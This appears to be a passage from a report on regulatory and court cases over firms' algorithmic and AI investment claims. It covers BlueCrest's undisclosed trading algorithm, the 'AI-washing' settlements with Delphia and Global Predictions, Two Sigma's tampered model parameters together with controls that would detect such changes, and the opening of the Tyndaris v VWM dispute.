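BlueCrest prepared questions and answers about the staff fund but told its sales team to "avoid it as a conversation topic unless absolutely necessary". Senior salespeople had argued for being open with investors from the start. In April 2012 a member of the UK unit's executive committee asked whether the firm should disclose how many traders had moved, but the FCA found that the firm made no further disclosure after that. The sequence below combines the FCA's findings with summaries by Davis Polk, Debevoise and Seward & Kissel of the SEC's order.

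| Date | Audience | What BlueCrest told them |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Readers of Form ADV | The staff fund's name, which later filings left out |
| July 2012 | BCI's independent directors | RMT was a "project" that was "in the early stages of development" |
| July 2012 | Readers of BCI's prospectus | A proprietary fund "may compete" with BCI for investments |
| From July 2013 | Readers of BCI's prospectus | The manager had no obligation to ensure fair treatment of investors |
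| September 2013 | Investors who asked about allocations to traders (prepared answer) | RMT was "additive" and not the "dominant contributor" |
| 2014 | Consultants who advised investors | RMT existed, but not that it earned less and was more volatile than the traders |
| June 2015 | Readers of BCI's prospectus | The staff fund's name, with its conflicts of interest still described as hypothetical |

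RMT had been trading clients' money for about six months when BlueCrest told the directors about the "project". That description had some basis, because the firm had labelled some of its early allocations "testing", but directors could easily have concluded that RMT was not yet in use. They also did not learn of the conflict of interest over fees or that RMT was underperforming the traders.

In answers it prepared in September 2013, BlueCrest stated that RMT's processes had "contributed positively since their introduction". This may have been true of RMT's total returns, but there had been a loss in June, and BlueCrest told staff not to disclose RMT's returns or the size of its allocation. By then RMT had been the fund's largest trading unit in all but three months since its introduction. BlueCrest also overstated how many traders BCI had by counting people who now traded for the staff fund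 and whose trades RMT copied.

Before 2014, the only hint of RMT in BlueCrest's marketing documents was an occasional reference to "quantitative strategies". According to Regulation Tomorrow, the SEC considered this inadequate because live traders can also follow quantitative strategies. In the same documents, BlueCrest praised its traders for managing BCI "in real time". The references to quantitative strategies did nothing to correct the belief that people were trading all of the money, though a short, general description of a model might be enough for a fund that clients know to be automated.

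The lack of disclosure also hid the causes of losses. In one case, RMT could not copy certain currency and bond options, which reduced BCI's profits by $28 million and left investors with the impression that the live traders were at fault.

In January 2014 a consultant that assessed funds for investors learned of BSMA by accident. BlueCrest answered only some of its questions, so in February the consultant lowered its rating of BCI's disclosure, and Bloomberg reported on the conflict of interest. Many investors withdrew their money. BCI had shrunk from a peak of $14.5 billion to $2.2 billion by December 2015, when BlueCrest stopped accepting outside money and prepared to return the outside money it still held.

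### The US settlement

On 8 December 2020 the SEC found that BlueCrest had broken antifraud provisions of two federal laws, the Securities Act and the Investment Advisers Act, as well as the rule that requires advisers to have adequate compliance policies. A firm can break these antifraud provisions, which include section 206(2) of the Advisers Act, through negligence alone. An SEC enforcement chief said that investors had received "an undisclosed algorithm that performed worse than those touted traders".

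BlueCrest agreed to be censured and to pay $170 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The total consisted of $107.6 million in profits, $25.2 million in interest and a $37.3 million penalty. The firm said it was pleased to resolve a matter that "primarily involved disclosures" more than five years old, according to Institutional Investor's *SEC Charges BlueCrest With Misleading Investors About Internal Fund*.

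The SEC did not prohibit managers from replacing traders with an algorithm or running a fund for their own staff. Seward & Kissel reads the ruling as allowing a manager to run the same strategies for clients and for itself if it makes appropriate disclosures. The SEC staff's *Proposed Plan of Distribution* would compensate US investors for the management fees they had paid. This avoided the much harder task of working out what BCI would have earned if the traders had stayed.

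### The UK case and the fight over redress

In 2021, the FCA fined BlueCrest's UK unit about £40.8 million and ordered the firm to pay investors redress that the regulator estimated at more than $700 million, according to Casemine's *Financial Conduct Authority v BlueCrest Capital Management (UK) LLP*. BlueCrest denied wrongdoing and took both decisions to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court.

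The FCA and BlueCrest disagreed about what the regulator had to prove before it could order redress. UK law sets four conditions for an industry-wide redress scheme: investors lost money, the firms' conduct caused the loss, the firms breached a duty, and investors could have sued over it. BlueCrest argued that the same conditions applied to an order against one firm, because the regulator could otherwise demand payment without showing any loss or wrongdoing. In June 2023 the tribunal agreed and struck out the FCA's case on redress. The tribunal also heavily criticised the regulator's apparent misunderstandings of how BlueCrest had structured its funds, according to FIN.'s *FCA succeeds in BlueCrest redress scheme appeal*.

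The Court of Appeal reversed this decision in October 2024. It held that the FCA could order redress from a single firm without meeting the four conditions, as long as the regulator acted rationally and in pursuit of its objectives. The ruling matters for other cases in which software replaces people, because it is hard to prove how much better the people would have done. BlueCrest's concern was also reasonable, since a regulator with this power could order a large payment without having to calculate a loss.

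The Supreme Court had agreed to hear BlueCrest's appeal in November 2025, but the firm and the FCA settled on 9 October. BlueCrest agreed to pay $101 million to UK and other non-US investors, about a seventh of the original estimate, and to cover the cost of distributing it. Investors who accept must give up certain claims against the firm. The FCA issued a public censure in place of the fine, partly because a fine would have left less money for investors. BlueCrest withdrew its appeal, so the Court of Appeal's ruling stands.

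In its final notice, the FCA found that the UK unit had failed to manage conflicts of interest fairly. The unit's main safeguard was that senior staff with a duty to both funds allocated traders between them, but all of those staff had money in the staff fund. According to Claims Journal (2025), BlueCrest said it had settled "to draw a line under the matter" and "does not accept the findings". No court decided the facts, because the Court of Appeal assumed the FCA's allegations were true to settle the legal questions.

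A trial might have tested one argument in BlueCrest's favour. The firm said the staff fund was meant to attract and keep senior people. If the traders would otherwise have left for a competitor, a late copy of their trades may have been better for BCI's clients than nothing. But the executives who made that judgment stood to gain from it, and the clients did not know they had a reason to consider withdrawing their money.

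## Delphia and Global Predictions: AI claims the firms could not support

On 18 March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two small advisers that had told ordinary savers they used AI they did not have. Delphia, based in Toronto, managed clients' portfolios automatically. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, ran a website that recommended how clients should divide their money. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024) describes these as the regulator's first explicit AI cases against investment advisers. But WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Two More "AI Washing" Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024) counts an earlier case, brought against Rockwell Capital Management in February 2024.

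### What Delphia claimed and what it had built

Delphia registered with the SEC in September 2019. It managed about $7 million, according to SEC Actions' *This Week In Securities Litigation (Week of March 25, 2024)* (2024). It planned to collect clients' social media, banking, credit card and online purchase data, and hoped to use machine learning to find signs in that data that a company was doing well. It told clients that its technology "turns your data into an unfair investing advantage", according to Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024).

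Delphia had investing algorithms and collected some client data intermittently between 2019 and 2023, but it never used that data in them. It told certain investors that it had not yet gathered enough data to learn anything useful, which is plausible. If it had 7,000 clients and 5% of them shopped at a particular retailer each month, that would be 350 shoppers, and the count would typically vary by about 5% by chance. Delphia would have needed about 200,000 clients to reduce this error to 1%, and a change of 1% or 2% in a retailer's sales can matter to investors.

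Nothing in its public statements suggested this problem. The dates and wording below come from Mayer Brown and from Crowell & Moring's *SEC Enforcement Actions Signal Enhanced Scrutiny Around "AI Washing"*.

| Where | When | What Delphia claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Form ADV brochure | 2019 to 2021 | Data from clients' accounts and questionnaires made its decisions "more robust and accurate" |
| Press release | December 2019 | It used machine learning to analyse members' collective data |
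| Website | November 2020 to August 2023 | Client data made its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed |
| Emails to new clients | 2021 and 2022 | It would pool their data "to power our algorithm" |
| Social media post | 2022, left up until 2023 | Its algorithm used members' data to select stocks |
| Press release | November 2022 | Its algorithms combined members' data with commercial data |

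SEC examiners asked about the earlier statements, and in July 2021 Delphia admitted that it had not used any client data and had no algorithm that could use it. It corrected its brochure the next month but did not mention the correction in the brochure's summary of material changes. An adviser may send existing clients only that summary each year, with an offer of the full document, so many clients could have missed the correction. In October Delphia told the examiners that it would review its other documents and correct any false statements about client data. It also created a compliance manager position and hired two outside compliance consultants.

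The claim stayed on the website for almost two more years, and Delphia kept making new claims. The SEC blamed the firm's process for approving advertising. Several employees and consultants took part in reviews, but Delphia had never clearly defined their responsibilities, and it had no social media policy. The firm could therefore correct the document the examiners had read while its staff kept emailing the old claim to new clients.

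Andrew Peek, Delphia's chief executive, called the SEC's press release "more of a marketing stunt", The Logic reported. He conceded that some of the firm's marketing had wrongly suggested that it used customers' data, and said he had not meant to dispute the facts. He had a small point, because the SEC (2024) announced that Delphia lacked the AI and machine learning capabilities it had claimed, which a reader could take to mean that the firm had no algorithms at all. But Delphia had presented its use of client data as its main advantage.

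### Global Predictions' claims

Global Predictions' platform, PortfolioPilot, made recommendations that clients could accept or ignore, so clients still made the decisions. They could ask a chatbot for advice, but according to Mayer Brown, it only passed on recommendations that other software had produced. Fox Business' *AI-powered investment platform becomes first non-human financial advisor regulated by SEC*, however, described PortfolioPilot as "ChatGPT-driven" and reported that the SEC had approved it, although registration with the SEC is not approval.

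Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not produce documents to support the claim. It was regulated in the sense that it had registered in August 2023. It was probably not the first, since EquBot had been advising the AIEQ fund with an AI model since 2017, although EquBot's client was a fund and not an individual. Davis Polk reads the order as alleging that Global Predictions did not use AI at all to make its recommendations.

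| Other claims | What the SEC found |
|---|---|
| The technology included expert AI-driven forecasts | It did not |
| Its models beat the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by 34% | The firm did not explain what the 34% measured and kept no records to support it |
| The platform had more than $6 billion of assets | The firm reported no assets under management on its Form ADV |
| Its tax-loss harvesting could save users "thousands of dollars" | It offered no such service |
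| Testimonials from users | Two of the people had business ties to the chief executive and one was a close relative, which the firm did not disclose |

The $6 billion was probably the value of accounts that users had linked to the platform and still managed themselves. The 34% figure is harder to interpret. Suppose the IMF's growth forecasts for ten countries miss by one percentage point on average. A firm's forecasts miss by 0.9 points on average, but by only 0.66 for one country. The firm could advertise an improvement of either 10% or 34%, and a reader could not tell which comparison it had made.

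According to Thomson Reuters, Global Predictions also showed hypothetical performance on its public website and YouTube without policies to ensure that this information suited the audience. JD Supra's *SEC Marketing Rule* adds that the firm misdescribed the period and benchmark for its model portfolios' returns.

Global Predictions contradicted its advertising in its client contract, where it denied giving "financial or investment advice". The contract also disclaimed liability for "any claim or demand". The SEC objected that clients might believe they had given up legal rights that they cannot waive. A spokesperson told PYMNTS that the firm had cooperated fully and had clarified in its marketing how it uses AI.

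### What the SEC had to show

The SEC found that both firms had violated sections 206(2) and 206(4) of the Advisers Act, as well as the Marketing Rule and the rule requiring adequate compliance policies. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty, about 3% of the money it managed, and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Each firm accepted a censure and an order not to repeat the violations, without admitting or denying the findings.

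The SEC had to show that a statement was untrue or misleading and that it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Under the Marketing Rule, it could instead show that the firm had no reasonable basis for believing it could support a material claim. It did not have to prove that any client lost money or that either firm meant to deceive. Delphia's claims about client data would have been false however well its portfolios performed, and an adviser that described its AI accurately would not have broken these rules just by losing money.

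Delphia's claims were clearly material, because the firm asked clients to hand over private data partly based on those claims. They were also easy to disprove once the firm admitted that the algorithm did not exist. For Global Predictions' claim to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor", the SEC could rely on the firm's lack of supporting documents. Thomson Reuters explains that if an adviser cannot produce records to support an advertising claim, examiners presume the adviser had no reasonable basis for it. This makes exaggeration riskier, because the firm has to find the evidence.

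Good evidence for a claim about who makes investment decisions would include daily records of the model version, the data it used, the positions it proposed and the orders the firm then sent. Suppose a firm advertises that "our AI selects every holding", but its records show that staff changed 60 of the model's 1,000 proposals. The records disprove "every" but support "94% of our positions follow the model's proposals without changes". A claim that the AI improves returns would need different evidence, such as the results of the same strategy without the AI.

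### Later cases

In October 2024 the SEC settled with Rimar Capital, its owner Itai Liptz and a board member, Clifford Boro. They had raised $3.725 million from 45 investors to develop an adviser that supposedly had an AI-driven platform for trading shares and crypto assets. According to *SEC Settles Charges for Defrauding Investors in "AI Washing" Scheme*, by Pedersen, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, Rimar had no such platform, and the coders and data systems it described were those of overseas companies it had no stake in. Rimar also claimed to manage $16 million to $20 million when it managed less than $2 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2024* (2024).

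Liptz had also spent company money on himself. The SEC (2024) announced that he agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty and $213,611 in profits and interest, and accepted an industry bar with the right to reapply after five years. Boro paid $60,000. The SEC charged Liptz under provisions that require intent or recklessness, but Boro only under provisions that cover negligence. It alleged that Boro, as a board member taking reasonable care, "should have known" the statements were false. A director who repeats a firm's AI claims without checking them therefore runs a personal risk. None of the parties admitted or denied the findings.

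In other cases, the AI claim was one part of a larger fraud. The founder of Tadrus Capital promised returns of up to 30% a year from AI-based high-frequency trading and took in more than $5.7 million from at least 31 people, most of them family, friends and members of his church community. According to the Department of Justice, he used no AI-based trading and put less than 1% of the money into legitimate investments. He received a 30-month prison sentence. In August 2024, the SEC also sued QZ Asset Management, a China-based adviser, alleging that it had falsely promised high returns from its own AI technology and complete protection of clients' money.

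In November 2024 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Kanen Flowers, who is very probably the manager Fortune profiled in 2020 for letting his system trade without human control. According to Investment Executive, they accused him of misleading investors about his fund's portfolio, performance and assets. The charges are only accusations and don't mean that the AI was fake, but they are a reason to distrust the returns he gave Fortune.

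### Enforcement under the current SEC

The SEC, chaired by Paul Atkins since April 2025, brought 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, down from 456 in fiscal 2025 and 583 in fiscal 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency has also withdrawn a proposed rule on advisers' use of predictive technology. But the law that the SEC applied to Delphia has not changed, and its examiners' priorities for 2026 still include the accuracy of firms' AI claims (Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues, *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers*, 2026). In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement chief said that staff were looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

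The SEC now puts more weight on outright fraud. Under Atkins, cases over fraudulent offerings had doubled by early 2026, while those over public companies' reporting had halved, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year End Update* (2026). Delphia was a real adviser that exaggerated, but two AI cases from autumn 2026 involve alleged outright fraud. Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026) reports that the SEC alleges two shell entities impersonated advisers at well-known firms, sent bogus AI trading signals over WhatsApp and took $12.5 million from more than 300 people. In the other case, BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange allegedly raised over $130 million with forged SEC certificates, a sham AI trading platform and promised returns of 60% a month, according to Romero's *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (2026). At that rate, $1,000 would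 grow to about $281,000 in a year.

Investment adviser cases still make up a large share of the SEC's total, but that share overstates how closely it polices real managers. The SEC sued six firms over false Forms ADV in November 2025 and brought another 38 such actions in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). Those 44 cases were nearly a fifth of the year's 235 standalone actions. One of the six firms, AI Financial Education Foundation, ignored a request for records to support its filing and now owes a penalty of $1,182,254, AltsWire reports. Although the firm had "AI" in its name, the SEC's case concerned basic facts such as its office address and its claim to be a private fund adviser.

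The Justice Department has also brought charges over technology companies' claims about AI. It charged the former chief executive of the start-up Nate (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*), and in April 2026 it unsealed charges against two former executives of iLearningEngines (Debevoise & Plimpton, *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives*, 2026). Neither company managed other people's investments.

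### Vague claims that are technically true

Critics can object that these cases catch only crude falsehoods. A lawyer quoted in InvestmentNews' *Another AI-washing case shows where SEC is headed* (2024) described the SEC's allegations up to then as "black-and-white", though he thought the SEC could move into a gray area. Delphia would have been much harder to charge if it had said only that it "uses advanced technology, including AI, to inform investment decisions". That sentence is true of a firm whose AI picks every share and of one whose analysts use a chatbot to summarise earnings calls. Enforcement may encourage such wording, because a lawyer who has read the Delphia order will advise clients to replace specific claims with vague ones, which tell investors less.

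The law also covers half-truths, such as BlueCrest's accurate but uninformative references to "quantitative strategies". Vagueness can itself cause trouble, as with the 34% claim, because a firm can't support a number without knowing what it measures.

This answer is good on the law but weaker on what happens in practice. To show that "AI informs our decisions" is misleading, the SEC would have to learn how much the AI does, establish what investors understood by the phrase, and persuade a judge that the difference mattered to them. In the BlueCrest case, it had internal documents, and the sums involved were large enough to justify the effort. It has much less reason to pursue a small adviser with a vague brochure, especially since it lost almost 18% of its staff in fiscal 2025. An examination exposed Delphia, but Boujoukos and colleagues expect more examinations by correspondence, fewer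 visits and fewer referrals to the enforcement division.

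## Two Sigma: live models that differed from the approved ones

Between November 2021 and August 2023, at least fourteen models at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, ran with changes that the firm had not authorised. Two Sigma had built and approved its models, whereas Delphia had never built the model it advertised. David Siegel and John Overdeck founded Two Sigma in 2001, and it now manages about $85 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma executive to exit amid ongoing founders' dispute*.

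Two Sigma decides what to buy and sell using models that forecast how securities will perform. After staff approve a model, it can influence many trades that nobody reviews individually. The approval protects clients only as long as the live model matches the one they approved.

In January 2025, the SEC announced a settlement with Two Sigma over findings that it had failed to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its models (SEC, 2025). Eight months later, the SEC sued Jian Wu, the researcher it accuses of changing the models, and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. The allegations against Wu are unproven.

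### How Two Sigma approved a model

According to the SEC's order, a researcher who wanted to use a new model had to write a white paper describing it. The firm also measured the correlation between the new model's forecasts and those of its existing models, and set a threshold for it. The firm gave small changes to an approved model a lighter review.

As at Numerai, the reason for a correlation test is that a new model helps mainly if it differs from the existing ones. If a fund divides its money equally between two uncorrelated models with the same volatility and Sharpe ratios of 1.0, the combination has a Sharpe ratio of 1.41. At a correlation of 0.8 the ratio is only 1.05, and if the second model is a perfect copy of the first, it stays at 1.0. A copy can be very profitable, but the firm could earn the same profit by putting more money into the original.

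A lighter review for small changes is also reasonable, since researchers constantly adjust their models and writing a full white paper for every edit would slow them down. But an edit as small as changing one number from 0.5 to zero can turn an original model into a near copy of another. Small changes can also add up. Ten successive edits that each increase a model's positions by 5% increase them by 63% in total. To identify which changes need a full review, a firm should therefore measure how much the model's forecasts differ from those of the last fully reviewed version.

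### A protected file and an open database

Two Sigma kept an approved model's code in a protected file. But it stored some models' parameters, the numbers that a machine-learning program estimates from data, in a separate database that many employees could edit. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) describes their access as "unfettered."

As a simplified example, the protected code might multiply a company's profit growth by *a* and its recent share price rise by *b*, then add the results. The database supplies *a* and *b*. If someone changes *b* from 0.1 to 3, the model will mainly favor companies whose share prices have recently risen, even though the approved code hasn't changed. Keeping parameters separate from code makes it easier to retrain a model on new data, and many software firms do something similar. But in machine learning the parameters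 determine most of what a model does, so protecting only the code leaves most of the model's behavior open to change.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Staff had by now warned about the open database |
| November 2021 | The alleged tampering began |
| May 2022 | An accidental overwrite in the database |
| June 2022 | Two Sigma introduced a system for requesting changes, with no substantive review |
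| August 2023 | Two Sigma discovered the unauthorised changes and suspended Wu |
| October 2023 | The firm introduced new controls and told investors |

The alleged tampering began more than two and a half years after the warnings, so Two Sigma had ample time to prevent it. The accidental overwrite in 2022 was a second warning. It showed that even an honest researcher could change what clients owned by typing the wrong number, so nobody had to suspect a colleague of dishonesty to see the danger.

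The request system the firm adopted in June 2022 made the database look better controlled than it was. Such a system records who asked for a change and when, which helps an investigator later. But if nobody checks whether a change is sensible, a researcher who describes a harmful edit as routine maintenance will get it through. The alleged tampering continued for another 14 months.

### How one parameter can enlarge a bet

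The changes affected decorrelation, a step that removes from a new model's forecast some of what an existing model already predicts. In a hypothetical example, an existing model gives a stock a score of 8 and a new model gives it 10. The firm adds the scores and buys in proportion to the total. To avoid counting the same idea twice, the new model subtracts half of the 8 overlapping points from its score.

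| Illustrative scores | As approved | Adjustment set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 8 | 8 |
| New model before adjustment | 10 | 10 |
| Adjustment for overlap | −4 | 0 |
| New model after adjustment | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 18 |

With the adjustment set to zero, the total is 18 instead of 14, so the fund buys about 29% more of the stock than intended, even though neither model has received new information about the company.

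The same parameter can decide whether a model passes the correlation test. Suppose the two models' unadjusted scores vary equally across stocks and have a correlation of 0.8, and the new model subtracts k times the existing model's score. The correlation between the adjusted scores and the existing model's is then

(0.8 − k) / √(1 − 1.6k + k²)

When k is 0.5 this comes to 0.45, and when k is zero it is 0.8. If the threshold were 0.5, a researcher could get a model approved with k at 0.5 and then set k to zero. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges something close to this. It says Wu told the firm that his models made unique forecasts, when his changes had caused them to effectively replicate those of other Two Sigma models.

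Enlarging one bet can also shrink others. Suppose a fund has $280 million to divide between the stock in the example and another that also scores 14. It should put $140 million into each, but after the change it puts $157.5 million into the first and $122.5 million into the second, which may have been the better investment. The SEC alleges that the changes altered the amounts, concentrations and frequencies of Two Sigma's trades for clients.

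### Why the gains were also a failure

The changes produced more than $400 million of unintended gains in some accounts and a shortfall of about $165 million in others. The net gain was at least $235 million, but the accounts belonged to different clients, so a client whose account fell short got no benefit from another's gain.

The accounts that gained had also taken risks Two Sigma had not intended. A fund that meant to buy $100 million of a stock but bought $129 million would earn an extra $2.9 million if the price rose 10% and lose an extra $2.9 million if it fell 10%. The firm makes the same mistake either way, before anyone knows how the price will move, so treating only the losses as errors would mean judging its controls by the direction of the market.

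Gains can also keep a faulty control in place longer, because clients and colleagues are less likely to question a manager who makes more than expected than one who loses money. An alarm set off only by losses would miss a model that makes money in a way nobody approved. The gains also become part of the track record, so a new investor could mistake the altered models' results for those of the approved strategy.

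A firm may also profit from the error. If an account pays a 20% performance fee, every $100 million of unintended gains earns the manager an extra $20 million. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports $450 million in gains, some of them in funds in which Two Sigma's employees invest. BlueCrest's executives also did better than some of their clients, but they had deliberately moved traders to the staff fund. The SEC alleges that Wu deceived Two Sigma, not that its management arranged for the staff funds to benefit.

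The cost of an altered model is easier to estimate than the cost of BlueCrest's missing traders. If a firm has kept the approved code and parameters and each day's data, it can rerun the approved model and compare the model's trades with the actual ones. The result is still an estimate, because orders of a different size would have moved prices differently.

### How pay rewarded the changes

Wu joined Two Sigma in 2018. According to his court petition, as described by ThinkAdvisor, his pay fell from $4.2 million in 2020 to $2.8 million in 2021, then rose to about $23 million for 2022, the first full year of the alleged tampering. West Side Spirit puts his 2022 pay at $23.5 million and reports that his models had earned the firm $470 million, which would make his pay 5% of the profit.

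Such a system might reward copying. In a hypothetical case, an existing model earns $100 million a year, and a new model based on a different idea would earn $20 million. A designer paid 5% of the new model's earnings would receive $1 million. If the designer secretly makes it copy the existing model and the firm gives it as much money, it also appears to earn $100 million, and the designer receives $5 million. The firm has then doubled its existing position and paid twice for the same idea.

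Measuring how much a new model adds to the firm's profit does not solve this, because doubling a profitable bet doubles the profit. It also doubles the risk, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same. A firm that paid researchers for improving the Sharpe ratio of its whole portfolio would therefore give the copy no credit. However, one year is rarely long enough to tell an improvement from luck, and a researcher could wait a decade for a fair bonus. Withholding part of each bonus for several years is a practical compromise, because it gives the firm time to find problems before it has paid in full.

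### The settlement and what investors learned

The SEC charged Two Sigma Investments and its affiliate Two Sigma Advisers with breaching their fiduciary duties and with compliance and supervisory failures. The firms agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. They had voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation. As with Delphia, the SEC did not have to show intent, but what the firm knew still mattered, because Two Sigma could have argued much more convincingly that it had been reasonably careful if it had learned of the weakness only in August 2023.

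The SEC also found that the firm had broken a whistleblower protection rule. Its separation agreements required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. The SEC treated this as a separate violation, but it also matters for model oversight. Outsiders can't inspect a private database, so employees who know about a weakness are among the few people who could report it.

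Two Sigma told investors in October 2023 that an employee had caused about $170 million in losses by manipulating its models. The same weakness allowed both the alleged tampering and the accidental overwrite of May 2022. Bridgewater generally does not expect to disclose software errors, and clients of a manager with a policy like that might not be told about a similar problem if it were accidental.

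The news came during a long dispute between the founders, Siegel and Overdeck. According to *Cofounders of a $60 billion hedge fund disagree about nearly everything* (Parmar, 2023), they disagreed about so much that the firm had reported their relationship as a material risk to clients. In the March 2023 filing, the firm warned that the tensions were affecting employees' ability to carry out key research, engineering and business projects. Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Faces SEC Scrutiny Over Rogue Researcher, WSJ Says* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the SEC was looking into both the tampering and the dispute.

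The dispute may help explain why the database stayed open for so long, but it is a poor excuse, because restricting who can edit a database is a modest engineering task that does not depend on the founders agreeing about succession. The founders gave up day-to-day management in 2024 and appointed two chief executives, though Overdeck later returned to the management committee. In October 2026 the firm was considering selling a minority stake to resolve the dispute, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma explores stake sale amid founders’ governance dispute*. The scandal does not seem to have driven clients away in large numbers, as the firm managed about $60 billion when the news broke and has since grown by around $25 billion.

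### The cases against Jian Wu

On 11 September 2025 prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Each count carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors allege that he waited until his models had been approved and released, then secretly changed their parameters to increase his pay (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). They also allege that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform and that, after the firm uncovered the scheme, he made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. Two Sigma fired him in 2024.

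The SEC sued him for securities fraud the same day. It is asking the court to make him give up his gains with interest and pay a penalty, and to bar him from working for an investment adviser. Prosecutors are also seeking forfeiture of his Manhattan apartment, West Side Spirit reports. They allege he bought it with part of his inflated pay.

In December 2023, long before the charges, Wu asked a court to make Two Sigma identify the employees who had spoken to investors and journalists about him, so that he could sue them for defamation. He blamed any loss on the firm's "abysmally weak controls and reckless investments decisions", and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. He also linked the weak controls to the founders' feud. The action ended in 2024, according to West Side Spirit.

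The SEC's findings against Two Sigma support the researcher's complaint about weak controls, but they do not clear him, because being able to change a parameter is different from having permission to change it. His claim about common practice could matter more, because the securities fraud charges largely depend on intent or recklessness. A researcher who saw colleagues openly editing live models might honestly have believed that the firm allowed it. The strongest evidence against that defence would be proof that he used misleading test data or tried to hide his changes, since someone who thinks a change is allowed has little reason to hide it. A trial would also have to establish whether his colleagues' changes were comparable, because correcting a typing error without approval is very different from turning off decorrelation.

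Such a trial may never take place. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and a US criminal trial generally cannot begin without the defendant. If he does not respond to the SEC's civil case, the agency could ask for a default judgment, but that would not test the evidence as a contested trial would. As of early December 2026, neither case had a reported ruling on the allegations.

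### Controls that check the running model

Most of the controls in this case, and many common ones elsewhere, check something other than whether the live model matches the approved version.

| Control | What it checks | Would it catch a changed parameter? |
|---|---|---|
| White paper and correlation test before release | The model as submitted | No |
| Protected code file | That the code is the same | No, if the parameters are elsewhere |
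| Request system | That someone asked for a change | Only if someone reviews the effect or looks for changes without requests |
| Restricted access | Who can make changes | It prevents many changes but does not detect them |
| Risk limits | Position size, borrowing or losses | Only if the change pushes the fund past a limit |
| Fingerprint of code and parameters | That both match the approved version | Yes |
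| Parallel run of the approved model | That both versions give the same forecasts | Yes |
| Correlation test on live forecasts | That the model is still different from others | Yes, if the change makes it a copy |

The simplest direct comparison uses a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different fingerprint. Before the market opens, software can calculate the fingerprint of each model's code and parameters together and compare it with the one recorded at approval. If they differ, the model does not trade until someone has found out why. This check takes little computation and is nearly impossible to evade, but it doesn't distinguish harmless changes from serious ones.

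A fingerprint check also works badly for a model that retrains itself every night, because the fingerprint changes each time. The firm can instead approve the training procedure and set a permitted range for each important parameter. For example, an adjustment approved at 0.50 might be allowed to vary between 0.45 and 0.55, so that a change to zero would stop the model. A large neural network may have millions of parameters with no individual meaning, so comparing forecasts is more useful. Checking live models is likely to become harder as firms such as Bridgewater build systems that learn continuously from their own performance.

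A fund can make that comparison by running the approved version alongside the live one on the same data and using software to measure how far their forecasts differ. In the illustrative example, the approved model would give the stock 6 points and the live one 10, and the discrepancy would be visible before the first trade. If a model has legitimately learned from new data, the gap should widen gradually, so a sudden jump deserves attention. Slow drift also needs a limit, because a model could otherwise move far from the approved version without triggering an alarm.

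Two Sigma could also have repeated its own correlation test on live forecasts, and this would have been the most direct check on the kind of change the SEC describes. The test needs very little time. Suppose a model's correlation with an existing one rises from 0.45 to 0.8. If it forecasts 1,000 stocks a day, the standard error of one day's measured correlation is about

(1 − 0.45²) / √1,000 ≈ 0.025

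The rise is 14 times the standard error. Forecasts for similar companies tend to move together, but even if the 1,000 stocks carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the standard error would be 0.11 and the rise would be about three times that. A firm could therefore notice the change within a day or two, whereas detecting it from the fund's returns could take years.

All three checks depend on who controls the reference copy. If the approved parameters sit in the same open database as the live ones, someone can change both and the comparison will show no difference. A separate team should therefore hold the approved version and the record of changes, and researchers should not be able to edit either. The changes allegedly made after the discovery are a reason to freeze a model's parameters and copy the logs as soon as an investigation begins.

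A match between the live and approved models shows only that the firm is running what it approved. If a researcher wins approval with misleading test data, as prosecutors allege, the problem is in the approved model, and the comparison will not detect it. To guard against that, people other than the model's designer have to choose the test data and rerun the tests before release.

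## Tyndaris v VWM: an investor's dispute over losses made by a trading system

The SEC brought the cases against BlueCrest, Delphia and Two Sigma, but investors can also sue a manager. One such dispute concerned K1, a computer system that traded on signals from news and social media. Tyndaris, an investment firm that Raffaele Costa founded in 2013, offered K1 to Samathur Li Kin-kan, the son of a Hong Kong property billionaire. Li invested through his company MMWWVWM, or VWM. In *Can he be sued?*, Beardsworth and Kumar described the dispute as the first known case of people going to court over investment losses triggered by autonomous machines.

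The English Commercial Court issued a ruling in the case in 2020 but never decided the main questions because the parties settled that May, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025). Most of the known facts therefore come from the parties' court papers and interviews, and no judge tested them at trial.

### What Li saw before he invested

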